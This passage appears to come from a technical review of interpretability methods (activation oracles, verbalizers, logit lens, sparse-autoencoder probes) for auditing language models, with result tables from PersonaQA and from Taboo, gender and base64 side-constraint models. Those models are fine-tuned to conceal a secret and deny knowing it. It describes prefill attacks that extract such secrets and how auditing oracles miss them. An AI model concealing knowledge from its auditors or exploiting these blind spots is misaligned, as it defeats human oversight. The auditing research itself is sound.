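Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, to test whether a verbalizer reports its own knowledge or that of the model whose activations it reads. Each person has a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. In the original version, these attributes fit stereotypes associated with the person's name, so someone with a Japanese name might come from Japan and like sushi. A shuffled version reassigns the attributes to break that link. A fantasy version invents the attributes as well as the people, so a model that hasn't trained on the data has no basis for a guess.

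Li and colleagues generated biographies and interviews for these people and fine-tuned a separate target model on each version. The verbalizers, Patchscopes and LIT, had not been trained on any of this material, so they could answer correctly only by reading the target's knowledge or by guessing. Li and colleagues tested a reader for comparison. The table gives the share of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B.

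| Attribute | Original: reader | Original: Patchscopes | Original: LIT | Shuffled: reader | Shuffled: Patchscopes | Shuffled: LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
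| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

On the fantasy version, the reader and both verbalizers scored 0.00 on every attribute, although Li and colleagues had checked that the target had learned the facts.

On the original version, LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time, twice as often as the reader. Its score fell to 3 percent on the shuffled version, even though the target had trained on those facts in the same way. Without the shuffled version, an experimenter might have concluded that LIT was reading the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues also took activations from the target trained on shuffled facts and graded the verbalizers' answers against the original, stereotyped facts. The verbalizers scored higher this way than when graded against the facts the target had learned. LIT most likely recovered the name, or something about it, and guessed the country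 from that. Its lead over the reader may again come from its training in giving short answers.

Patchscopes kept some of its accuracy on the shuffled version, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, because there are few common sports and games and Patchscopes gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer. Their explanation is plausible because Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of naming the right game, at least one would succeed 28 percent of the time. Shuffling the activations would have measured this guessing rate directly.

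The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret, because a correct answer required the verbalizer to write the name of an invented food it had never seen. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and a verbalizer can fail to express information that the activation contains. The zeros therefore show that these verbalizers couldn't report facts unfamiliar to them, but not that the activations lacked those facts.

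Li and colleagues next removed the vocabulary problem by training the verbalizer on the fantasy facts as well. They used an extended dataset with 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute. They also trained a logistic classifier on the target's activations for 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. Then they kept the verbalizer that knew the facts but took activations from an ordinary Llama that had never trained on them.

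| Attribute | Both know: Patchscopes | Both know: LIT | Classifier on informed target | Only verbalizer knows: Patchscopes | Only verbalizer knows: LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
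| Board game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

In the reverse test, a verbalizer that faithfully described the target's knowledge would have scored zero, apart from lucky guesses, but the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. With ten equally common values, a single guess would be right 10 percent of the time, which could explain LIT's 0.12 on countries but hardly its 0.45 on foods. On average, both verbalizers scored as well when the target didn't know the facts as when it did.

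The ordinary random-input controls could have missed this failure. If the verbalizer recovered a person's name from the activations and then drew on its own memory, it would have failed when given noise or another person's activations, so researchers using either control would have attributed its correct answers to the activations. Only the reverse test, which used a target without the facts, showed that the verbalizer needed just the name.

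These experiments don't rule out better verbalizers. The classifier averaged only 0.25, so the target's activations may not have represented the facts in a form that any simple method could read. Li and colleagues tested models with about 8 billion parameters and acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently. Patchscopes' average accuracy also went from 0.38 to 0.49 when they reran their earlier test on real-world facts with the jobs arranged differently on their processors, so small differences between its scores deserve little weight. But neither the classifier's low score nor the models' size explains the result of the reverse test, in which the verbalizers supplied facts that the target didn't have.

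One response is to separate reading the activations from answering the question. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text inversion to rebuild text from the activations, then has a separate, unmodified model answer from that text. That model can still draw on its own knowledge, but an experimenter can check whether the rebuilt text contains the answer. If the answer is a country and the text contains only a person's name, the country must have come from somewhere else. As with other text inversion, though, the rebuilt text is unlikely to contain anything that the target model added.

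Li and colleagues suggest looking instead for questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text. Suppose the target answers that a person comes from Brazil, and the verbalizer alone answers Japan. If the verbalizer switches to Brazil when given the target's activations, its own knowledge can't explain the new answer.

### Oracles with missing or mismatched activations

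Jakkli and colleagues repeated their test on topics that Qwen censors, this time without giving the oracle any activations. The oracle detected the censorship in seven of nine attempts, compared with five when it had activations. The difference is too small to show that activations hurt, but there is no sign that they helped. The oracle is a copy of Qwen, so it could rely on its own memory and the question. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training it to answer many kinds of questions had also weakened its tendency to refuse.

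With activations, the oracle distinguished sensitive topics from ordinary ones every time, which is easy to do by recovering a few words of the prompt. The oracle worked best with activations from the user's message, where the topic appears, and poorly with those from the single token that opens the assistant's turn. This fits an oracle that picks up the topic and fills in the rest from what it learned in training.

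Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen arithmetic problems to solve without written reasoning, took the activations just before it answered, and asked the oracle whether Qwen was about to produce a number. This worked like a swap, because the activations changed from one problem to the next while the question stayed the same. The oracle answered "the number 10" for problems whose true answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When asked what Qwen was planning to answer, it usually gave 12. It produced the same stock numbers even for 1 + 1.

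The longer sums are weak evidence against the oracle. Without written reasoning, Qwen may not have worked out −8369 before it started to answer, in which case the activations didn't contain the number. That explanation doesn't work for 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues mention another possibility, that the right number was high on the oracle's list of candidates but ranked below a habitual answer. An experimenter could test this by comparing the probability the oracle gives "2" when it reads activations from 1 + 1 with the probability when it reads activations from other sums. Either way, testing only a problem whose answer was 10 would have made the oracle look successful without showing that it had read the answer from the activations.

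Their matched-token test controls for the text more tightly. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one version that contained all the necessary information and one that left something out. One pair described a swimming pool either as 25 meters long and 10 wide or only as having a floor area of 250 square meters. They collected 54 phrases from Qwen's reasoning on these problems that gave no hint of whether anything was missing, such as "That means we only need to". They asked the oracle about missing information in three conditions.

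| Problem given to Qwen | Words at the probed tokens | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the reasoning on the complete problem | 57% |

When the words at the probed tokens were the same, the oracle's answers stayed the same for complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases. They should have changed if the oracle had detected Qwen's confusion. The higher rate of 78 percent appeared only when the wording could also differ, which suggests that the oracle was responding to the words. It never identified what was missing from the incomplete problems, and all of its reports about the complete ones were made up.

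This result may mean that the oracle can't read the difference, or that the activations at a phrase like "No, because it's a" don't represent that the pool's length is missing. A classifier probe trained to tell the matched cases apart would help decide which. Comparing the oracle's probability of reporting missing information within each pair would also help, because a small shift in that probability may not change the answer.

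The oracle changed its answer in 10 of the 15 edited transcripts described earlier, which also changed the context and left the probed tokens alone. Eight of the new answers were correct and two were wrong. In the matched-token test, it changed its answer in only 1 of 54 cases. The location of the change may explain the difference. The keywords that the oracle repeated in its correct updates were right next to the probed tokens, whereas the missing dimensions of a swimming pool would have appeared much further back, in the problem itself. About 600,000 of the oracle's roughly one million training examples involved predicting neighboring words, so it was heavily trained to recover nearby text. The 15 transcripts are also a favorable sample, because Jakkli and colleagues picked ones on which the oracle had already found the original reason.

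### Evidence that verbalizers do read activations

The same oracle clearly uses its input in other tests. Jakkli and colleagues asked it to predict the words before and after a probed stretch of reasoning. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of its predicted words that were correct with the share of the correct words that it predicted. It scored 0.45 on preceding words and 0.38 on following ones, while a language model that saw the probed words as text scored 0.20 and 0.30. The oracle's advantage was larger for preceding words, as expected, since an activation contains information from earlier tokens. This is good evidence that the oracle reads activations, but an experimenter could have looked up the text it recovered.

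Steering shows that a verbalizer can also read something that isn't in the text. In the pirate experiment described earlier, Jakkli and colleagues varied the strength of the vector from 0 to 1 and asked the oracle five questions at each strength. At 0.15, the oracle already mentioned the sea, though a reader noticed nothing in Qwen's reply. At 0.5, Qwen was talking like a pirate. At 1, it produced only a string of fours, and the oracle's answers were empty.

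Some of the oracle's other descriptions at 0.15, such as "feeling adventurous and eager to explore new places", might fit a cheerful reply from an unsteered model. The mention of the sea is much harder to explain without the steering vector. Running the oracle on the unsteered activations, at strength 0, is the right control because the prompt and questions stay the same. If the sea appears only after the vector is added, the oracle must have gotten it from the vector.

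A steering vector may be easier to read than a conclusion the model reaches by itself, because experimenters add the same vector repeatedly, whereas the model's conclusion may be weakly represented and confined to a few tokens. Jakkli and colleagues cite research by Minder and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuning a model to have a secret may have an effect similar to adding a large constant vector. That would explain why oracles do well on such models and badly on ordinary reasoning.

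One of the five questions was whether the model was behaving strangely. A yes to that question is also weaker evidence than a report of pirates. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, where models reported on their own activations, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often detect when researchers had injected a concept. But they also often reported an injection when a prompt told them to be obsessed with a concept and nothing had been injected. They seem to have detected that something was unusual, but not what kind of intervention had caused it. The same control would work for an oracle. If it gives the same answer after a pirate prompt as after a pirate vector, it can read pirate content, but its answer doesn't distinguish whether the content came from a prompt or a vector.

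Training meant to make verbalizers more accurate can reduce this sensitivity. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes further training in which a language model judged the verbalizer's claims, rewarding true ones and penalizing false ones. Claims that could be checked against the surrounding text became substantially more accurate, but the verbalizer became less sensitive to steering. Rewarding claims that a judge can verify from the text may push a verbalizer toward describing the text. If so, a verbalizer that makes fewer false claims isn't necessarily better at finding hidden knowledge.

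Verbalizers can also recover words that a model has been trained not to output. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers were trained on four ordinary models, then applied to activations from copies fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They produced that word at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several explainer models to say what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. For a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names". The explainer receives the vector and its layer number but no transcript, and the question contains no clues to the answer.

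For directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a language model judged how closely each answer matched a reference description. For ordinary activations, another model used the answer to predict where the vector would be active, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. The table shows both scores on a scale with a maximum of 100.

| Explainer | Match with reference description | Prediction from description of ordinary activations |
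|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting translation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained ordinary activations better than Qwen or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. It also beat a method that copied the description of the most similar direction in the training data, so memorizing descriptions can't account for its whole score. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internals and can learn to use it.

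Singh and colleagues reply that this advantage follows from the architecture. A model already computes with its own activations, while a different model must first learn to translate them. The results in the table support this reply and suggest that having similar activations matters more than being the same model. Close relatives of the target did about as well as the target, and the 70B model improved from 12.6 to 33.8 when Li, Guo and colleagues pretrained the layer that translated the target's activations into its own.

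This weakens the case for introspection but strengthens the case that explainers read their input, because a better translation of the vector wouldn't have helped an explainer that answered without using it. Cross-model results from Li and colleagues, who built PersonaQA, also suggest that explainers read their input. They trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations and asked it for the currencies of countries. Ministral answered 85 percent correctly when given the text but none when given Llama's activations. Llama answered 79 percent correctly when reading its own activations. Knowing the currencies didn't help Ministral when it couldn't recover the country. As with noise, though, the unfamiliar vectors may simply have disrupted its answers.

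Li, Guo and colleagues also found that a copy of the model being explained had an advantage when explainers received only text. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: B", and explainers had to predict how its answer would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83 percent of the time, and a trained Llama 58 percent. The copy can arrive at Qwen's answer by processing the question much as Qwen does, without reading Qwen's activations, so this result is little evidence about verbalizers.

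The verbalizers that read a target model's activations best are also the most likely to have learned the answer already. A copy of the target reads its activations well but has learned the same facts. An unrelated model that might not have learned them reads the activations poorly. A copy made before the target learned the fact avoids much of this problem, provided that fine-tuning hasn't changed the target's activations too much for the copy to read.

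### Whether improved oracles do better

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix several of the problems Jakkli and colleagues had found. They replaced the LatentQA training questions with questions about what the target would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the preceding text but plausibly answerable from the target's activations. They also trained on text the target had written, supplied activations from five neighboring layers, and doubled the strength at which they added them. The average score on AObench, their collection of tests, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions produced the largest single improvement.

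One AObench test gives the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test, so the new oracle probably depends less on the probed words alone. But the test doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so an oracle that invented a different story for each context would score well. Bauer and colleagues also tried rewarding oracles for changing their answers in this way and for other qualities, such as specificity, and found that some scores rose while others fell.

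The evidence on missing information and arithmetic is less clear. Bauer and colleagues average these two tests with two others, on whether the oracle makes obviously false claims and whether it recognizes the subject of a problem, to measure how well it avoids hallucination. They report that this average rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent, after allowing for an early setback that they attribute to the oracle's more specific claims. The average can rise even if the oracle still answers "10" to every sum, so it doesn't show whether the stock answers have gone. The new oracle was more specific, scoring 0.205 compared with 0.076 for the original, but there is plenty of room for improvement. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say that their oracles still hallucinate frequently.

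They also recommend asking an oracle the same question ten times and trusting an answer only if the oracle gives it most of the time. On the Taboo task, the oracle's accuracy was 46.6 percent without this filter. Requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree left only 19.4 percent of the cases, but the oracle was right in 94.3 percent of them. The filter removes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but it can't remove a habitual answer, such as "10" ten times out of ten. To catch that, the experimenter still has to give the oracle the activations from a different sum.

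## Experiments with a secret planted in the model

When an activation oracle gives a wrong answer, it may have misread the activations, or the target model may not have had the answer. Jakkli and colleagues had this problem with long sums, because Qwen might not have computed the result before it replied. Researchers can remove the doubt by training a secret into a model and then training the model not to reveal it, which gives them a known answer to score every method against. They also have the original model, which lacks the secret, and can train other copies with different secrets to test whether a method tells the copies apart.

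In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of secret-keeping model and used them to compare probes with methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. They took the format from an earlier auditing game, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective.

### Three kinds of secret

Each Taboo model has a secret word, either "gold", "moon" or "flag". Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a word without writing it, and on 150 examples in which it declines to reveal the word. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

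The gender models act as though they know whether the user is a man or a woman. Their training data includes 500 questions, such as how much iron the user needs each day. The answers always fit a woman in one version of the data and a man in the other. Further examples taught the models to deny knowing the user's gender.

The side-constraint model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question along with an instruction encoded in base64, such as to answer in the style of a telegram. It learned to follow the instruction without revealing it.

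Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models use their secrets. When they asked a Taboo model for a hint about any word, it tended to hint at its secret word. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions whose correct answers depend on the user's gender. All three kinds of model scored about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt.

The side constraint differs from the other two secrets because it is in the prompt, encoded in base64. Cywiński and colleagues hid it from their reader by choosing one that can't decode base64. Anyone with a decoder can still read it, so a probe that finds the constraint has found only what was already in the text.

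### Scores with and without access to the activations

In each trial, a small language model called the auditor is given a prompt, the target's reply and any information the method adds, and then guesses the secret. It gets one guess if the secret is a word or a gender. If the secret is a side constraint, it gets five, and GPT-4 scores the closest guess from 0 to 100 for how similar it is in meaning to the real constraint. Standard prompts are ordinary requests, such as asking a Taboo model for a hint, while direct prompts press the model to reveal its secret.

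The simplest input-output method is to ask the model for the secret and read the reply. The experimenter can also sample the reply at a high temperature, or include many examples in the prompt of an assistant revealing secrets. Another method is prefilling, where the experimenter writes the start of the assistant's reply, or of the user's next message, and lets the model continue. Continuing the user's message may help because the model learned to keep its secret only when writing as the assistant.

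The logit lens needs access to the activations. After its last layer, a language model multiplies its activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens does this with an activation from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The auditor receives the most probable tokens (100 for a Taboo model). Token similarity, a method closely related to the logit lens, compares the activation with each token's input embedding.

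Cywiński and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders trained on the original models. They scored each latent $f$ by its average activity $\bar a_f$ at the chosen tokens and the share $d_f$ of tokens in ordinary text on which it is active:

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

For the same activity, a latent active on one token in 1,000 scores ten times as high as one active on half of all tokens. The auditor receives either descriptions of the top latents or the tokens closest to them. The table shows the scores on direct prompts.

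| What the auditor receives besides the prompt and reply | Secret word | Side constraint | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| A reply sampled at high temperature | 1.6% | 23.0 | 59.8% |
| A reply after many examples of revealed secrets | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| A continuation of a prefilled reply | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| A continuation of a prefilled user message | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |
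| A reply written with noise added to the activations | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| Logit lens tokens | 4.1% | 21.4 | 66.2% |
| Token similarity | 2.8% | 52.2 | 57.9% |
| Descriptions of autoencoder latents | 1.4% | 26.3 | 87.0% |
| Tokens closest to autoencoder latents | 2.9% | 42.5 | 60.7% |

Prefilled text scored highest on all three secrets. The gender models deny knowing the user's gender when asked, but anyone who can write the start of a message can get it from them. The gender therefore isn't privileged information in Li and colleagues' sense, although it is hidden from an auditor who only asks questions. Always writing "female" couldn't explain the result, because the scores average over a female and a male version, and it would score 50 percent.

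The result for the side constraint is weaker evidence about the planted secret. Cywiński and colleagues note that the original Llama could already decode some base64. Prefilled text might get the original model to decode the instruction too, so the same test should be run on that model for comparison.

Tuning also improved the results from prefilled text. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten beginnings for the gender models' replies on a separate set of prompts and kept the best one. Success ranged from 45 to 88 percent. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose a beginning this way, though it would be some guide if several beginnings led to the same answer.

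The sampling scores don't measure what many replies would reveal together. Cywiński and colleagues drew ten replies to each direct prompt for the Taboo and gender models but averaged the results, so 1.1 percent is the auditor's success rate per reply. An auditor that sometimes guesses "gold" or "moon" could reach that rate even if the model disclosed nothing. High temperature helped the auditor guess gender partly because the less coherent replies sometimes contained gendered emoji.

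No method did well on the secret word when the model was questioned directly. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weak result for prefilled text to fine-tuning that strongly suppresses the exact English word. Variants that didn't depend on that word did notably better. They think the probes failed because a model can refuse without representing the word.

On standard prompts, they ran each probe on the original model as well as the secret-keeping one.

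| What the auditor receives | Word: tuned model | Word: original | Constraint: tuned model | Constraint: original | Gender: tuned model | Gender: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1% | – | 23.7 | – | 51.8% | – |
| Plus logit lens tokens | 84.0% | 19.4% | 18.5 | 13.3 | 68.2% | 51.5% |
| Plus token similarity | 85.1% | 29.9% | 48.8 | 27.4 | 55.7% | 49.3% |
| Plus latent descriptions | 62.4% | 19.0% | 19.9 | 6.0 | 85.4% | 50.0% |
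| Plus tokens closest to latents | 84.7% | 8.9% | 35.0 | 14.2 | 57.6% | 42.4% |

The first row is a transcript-in-prompt comparison. The auditor named the secret word from the hint alone 42 percent of the time, and token lists from the activations doubled that rate. The activations came from the tokens that open the assistant's turn, before the model had written a hint, so the lists couldn't have picked up clues from the hint. Lists from the original model didn't help, so the useful information came from training the model on the secret.

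Those lists lowered the auditor's score because irrelevant words misled it. Subtracting the original model's score from the tuned model's would therefore overstate how much the logit lens helped with the secret word. The difference is 65 points, but the lens added only 42 to what the auditor scored without it. On the side constraint, the auditor scored higher with the logit lens on the tuned model than on the original, but lower than with the transcript alone. The tuned model's tokens carried some information about the instruction, but not enough to offset the distraction from irrelevant words.

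Even the 42 points may be an overestimate, because the auditor for the Taboo models is Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and a stronger auditor would probably solve more of the hints. This is less of a problem for the gender result, where descriptions of latents raised the score from 52 to 85 percent. Cywiński and colleagues chose standard prompts to which the user's gender is rarely relevant, so even a stronger auditor would have little evidence to use.

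The logit lens results for the secret word also drop from 84 percent when the model is about to give a hint to 4 percent when someone demands the word. The word is in the weights in both cases, so the model may represent it only when the response depends on it. But an auditor can also use a hint to pick the matching word from a list of 100, which isn't possible with a refusal. Counting how often the secret word appears anywhere in the list would show how much of the drop is due to the activations.

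### Activation oracles on the same models

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on activations from the original models and then gave them activations from the secret-keeping ones, using the direct prompts. They asked each oracle a single question and scored its answer without an auditor. They compared these scores with the ones Cywiński and colleagues had reported.

| Secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier method that reads activations | Best input-output method |
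|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% | 7% |
| User's gender | 97% | 87% | 98% |
| Side constraint | 59% | 52% | 97% |

The oracle beat every earlier method on the secret word and roughly matched prefilled text on gender. On the side constraint, it did slightly better than the earlier probes and much worse than prefilled text.

The results are only partly comparable with those of earlier probes. Cywiński and colleagues' baseline for the secret word averages over three words, while Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 Taboo models. The baselines also depend on how well a small auditor could interpret a list of words. For the side constraint, the auditor was a model that can't decode base64, and the 52 percent comes from token similarity. The oracle was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which can decode some base64. It received activations from the whole prompt, including the encoded instruction,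 so it may have recovered the string and decoded it itself. The oracle's seven-point lead is too small to show that it reads activations better.

Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Choosing between two questions gives a smaller advantage than trying ten beginnings for a prefilled reply, as Cywiński and colleagues did. The choice of which tokens' activations to give the oracle made a larger difference. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data named the secret word 4.4 percent of the time when it received activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6 percent when it received only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which of these settings to use.

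Karvonen and colleagues do not report a run on these tasks with the activations removed or taken from the original model. Their "original model" baseline is a different comparison, in which an untrained reader receives the secret-keeping model's activations. For the secret word, though, using many models with different secrets does much of the work of a control. Suppose the oracle ignores its activations and names word $w$ with probability $P(w)$. Tested equally often on $N$ models, each with a different word, it would achieve

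$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} P(w) \le \frac{1}{N}$$

For 20 words, that is at most 5 percent. The same limit applies to anyone who reads the prompts, because the prompts are the same for every model. The oracle's 21 percent must therefore reflect something that the secret training changed in the activations. The limit for gender is 50 percent, if the 97 percent is an average over both versions. The side constraint has no such limit, because each prompt contains its own secret.

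### Traces of training in unrelated text

Fine-tuning can put a secret word into the activations in two ways. It can teach the model to represent the word when a prompt calls for it, or it can shift the activations in the same direction on every prompt. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong evidence of the second. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a fine-tuned model and its original, took the activations at each of the first five tokens from a middle layer, and averaged the difference:

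$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average over texts of } \left(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

The differences were related to the fine-tuning even though the texts were not. One model had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers. When Minder and colleagues applied Patchscopes to its difference vector, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across 33 models, including six that play Taboo, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding the vector to a model's activations during an ordinary conversation also made the model write text like its fine-tuning data.

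Minder and colleagues then asked an agent built on GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned in fine-tuning. The agent identified at least the general subject for 91 percent of the models when it had the difference vectors and up to five questions to the models, but for 39 percent without the vectors, even with 50 questions. It did well without the vectors on the Taboo models, whose replies state openly that they are playing a guessing game.

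Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, a model can improve its predictions by representing the theme all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the difference vector with the original model's values. Predictions became worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, but improved on web text in two of the three.

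Unrelated text run through a tuned model is therefore not a null input. If an oracle names "moon" while the model is doing a sum, the answer may reflect a fixed trace of the fine-tuning, even if the model isn't using the word for anything. Running the same text through the original model would rule out a lucky guess. To find out whether the model is representing the secret for the current task, the experimenter also needs to compare a text that calls for the secret with one that doesn't, both run through the tuned model.

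*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* interprets the same result in two conflicting ways. It tests whether oracles can identify a model's secret word from its activations on questions such as "What is 15 times 27?". The main text treats identifying the word as a sign that fine-tuning left a persistent trace, while the appendix calls the questions a negative control on which identifying it would indicate bias or fabrication.

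The study's results suggest that such traces may be hard for an oracle to read. The study trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints but keep one of five words secret, using training data that contained no ordinary chat. It then gave their activations to an oracle trained on ordinary Qwen. The table shows the secret word's median rank among all the tokens the oracle could write, where 1 is best. The ranks were estimated by applying the logit lens to a late layer of the oracle.

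| Text the activations came from | book | flag | leaf | moon | wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a hint | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A user asks it to think of the word | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| A user asks for a hint and the reply is a stock phrase | 7 | 245 | 5,842 | 193 | 237 |
| Unrelated question | 1,411 | 12,400 | 61,700 | 4,015 | 18,900 |

On unrelated questions, the secret word ranked far from the top. Minder and colleagues could read the traces in their models because they subtracted the original model's activations, which removes most of what the text contributes. The oracle received the tuned model's activations without that subtraction. For these models, a fixed trace alone is unlikely to explain a correct reading on a hint.

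The secret word may still come from the hint, since the oracle could recover the clues and solve the riddle. The stock replies, such as "I understand", contain no clues, so they test for this. On them, four of the five secret words still ranked in the top 250, but well below their ranks on hints, so the clues probably helped.

Classifier probes identified the secret word with more than 98 percent accuracy from activations on unrelated questions. This accuracy may not reflect a strong trace of the word, because the study trained and tested the probes on activations from the same models. Each word had only four models, so a probe could have learned to recognize each model by some quirk unrelated to its word. Training on three models per word and testing on the fourth would show whether the probes relied on such quirks.

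Some researchers read fine-tuning traces on purpose, because they want to know what the model learned in fine-tuning rather than what it is thinking about. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give bad advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine. They gave an oracle the difference between the tuned and original models' activations on the first ten tokens of an unrelated request for a joke. An agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for naming the right subject. Minder and colleagues' tools did equally well, and agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse.

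Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning weakens the trace. Minder and colleagues added web text to 40,000 documents that taught small models false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of web text and documents, no agent had an average score above 2 out of 5. With twice as much web text as documents, steering with the difference vector had almost no effect, but Patchscopes still found some relevant tokens in Qwen3 1.7B.

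Cywiński and colleagues applied the same idea by including ordinary chat in the training data. In an earlier draft of their study, the Taboo and gender models were trained without any chat data, and the probes looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The models described here were trained on ten times as much ordinary chat as secret material.

Minder and colleagues tested mixing systematically on only three small models, with web text instead of chat. Mixing weakened the planted facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so a probe may miss a fact only because the model barely learned it. Mixing also doesn't always remove the trace. Half of the training data for Karvonen and colleagues' bad-advice models was ordinary chat, and the agents could still identify the subject from the differences.

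Even when the training data is well mixed, the model learns its secret in one short round of training on one theme. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of the much broader training that turns a model into a chat assistant. A probe's success on planted secrets may therefore overstate how well it would find something a model picked up during ordinary training.

### Secrets that an oracle learns not to report

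Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models, before anyone had planted a secret. An auditor may have only the finished model to train an oracle on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, published in July 2026, tested this case by comparing an oracle trained on ordinary Qwen with oracles trained on models that kept a secret word. The difference was clearest for models that had learned to give hints and whose training contained no ordinary chat.

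| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the secret word | Names it or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Training the oracle on any secret-keeping model made it worse, but training it on one with the same word made it far worse. The exact figures need some caution because the averages may leave out some of the harder texts. The study describes them as covering every kind of text, including unrelated questions, but elsewhere gives the ordinary oracle 93 percent on hints, the easiest kind. All the oracles did worse, and differed less, with models that had learned to refuse instead of giving hints.

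The affected oracles still contained the information. With activations from hints, a classifier probe on a late layer of the oracle identified the secret word about 93 percent of the time, about as often as in the ordinary oracle. But the oracle trained on a "leaf" model ranked "leaf" about 8,800th among possible tokens, down from third. Removing the oracle's own fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the right word's probability than removing it from other layers.

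According to the paper's appendix, every oracle started as ordinary Qwen3-8B and trained on the same questions. Only the source of the activations differed, so the oracle can't have inherited secrecy from the model it reads. More likely, the secret word left a trace in every activation the oracle trained on but was never part of a correct answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

An oracle's failure to report a secret is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is as likely to have a secret word as not, and the oracle never names a word when there is none. If the oracle finds 94 percent of secret words, a failure to name one lowers the probability of a secret from 50 to 6 percent. If it finds 35 percent, the probability falls only to 39 percent. Karvonen and colleagues reported 21 percent under direct questioning, which would lower the probability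 only to 44 percent, even though their oracle had no such blind spot.

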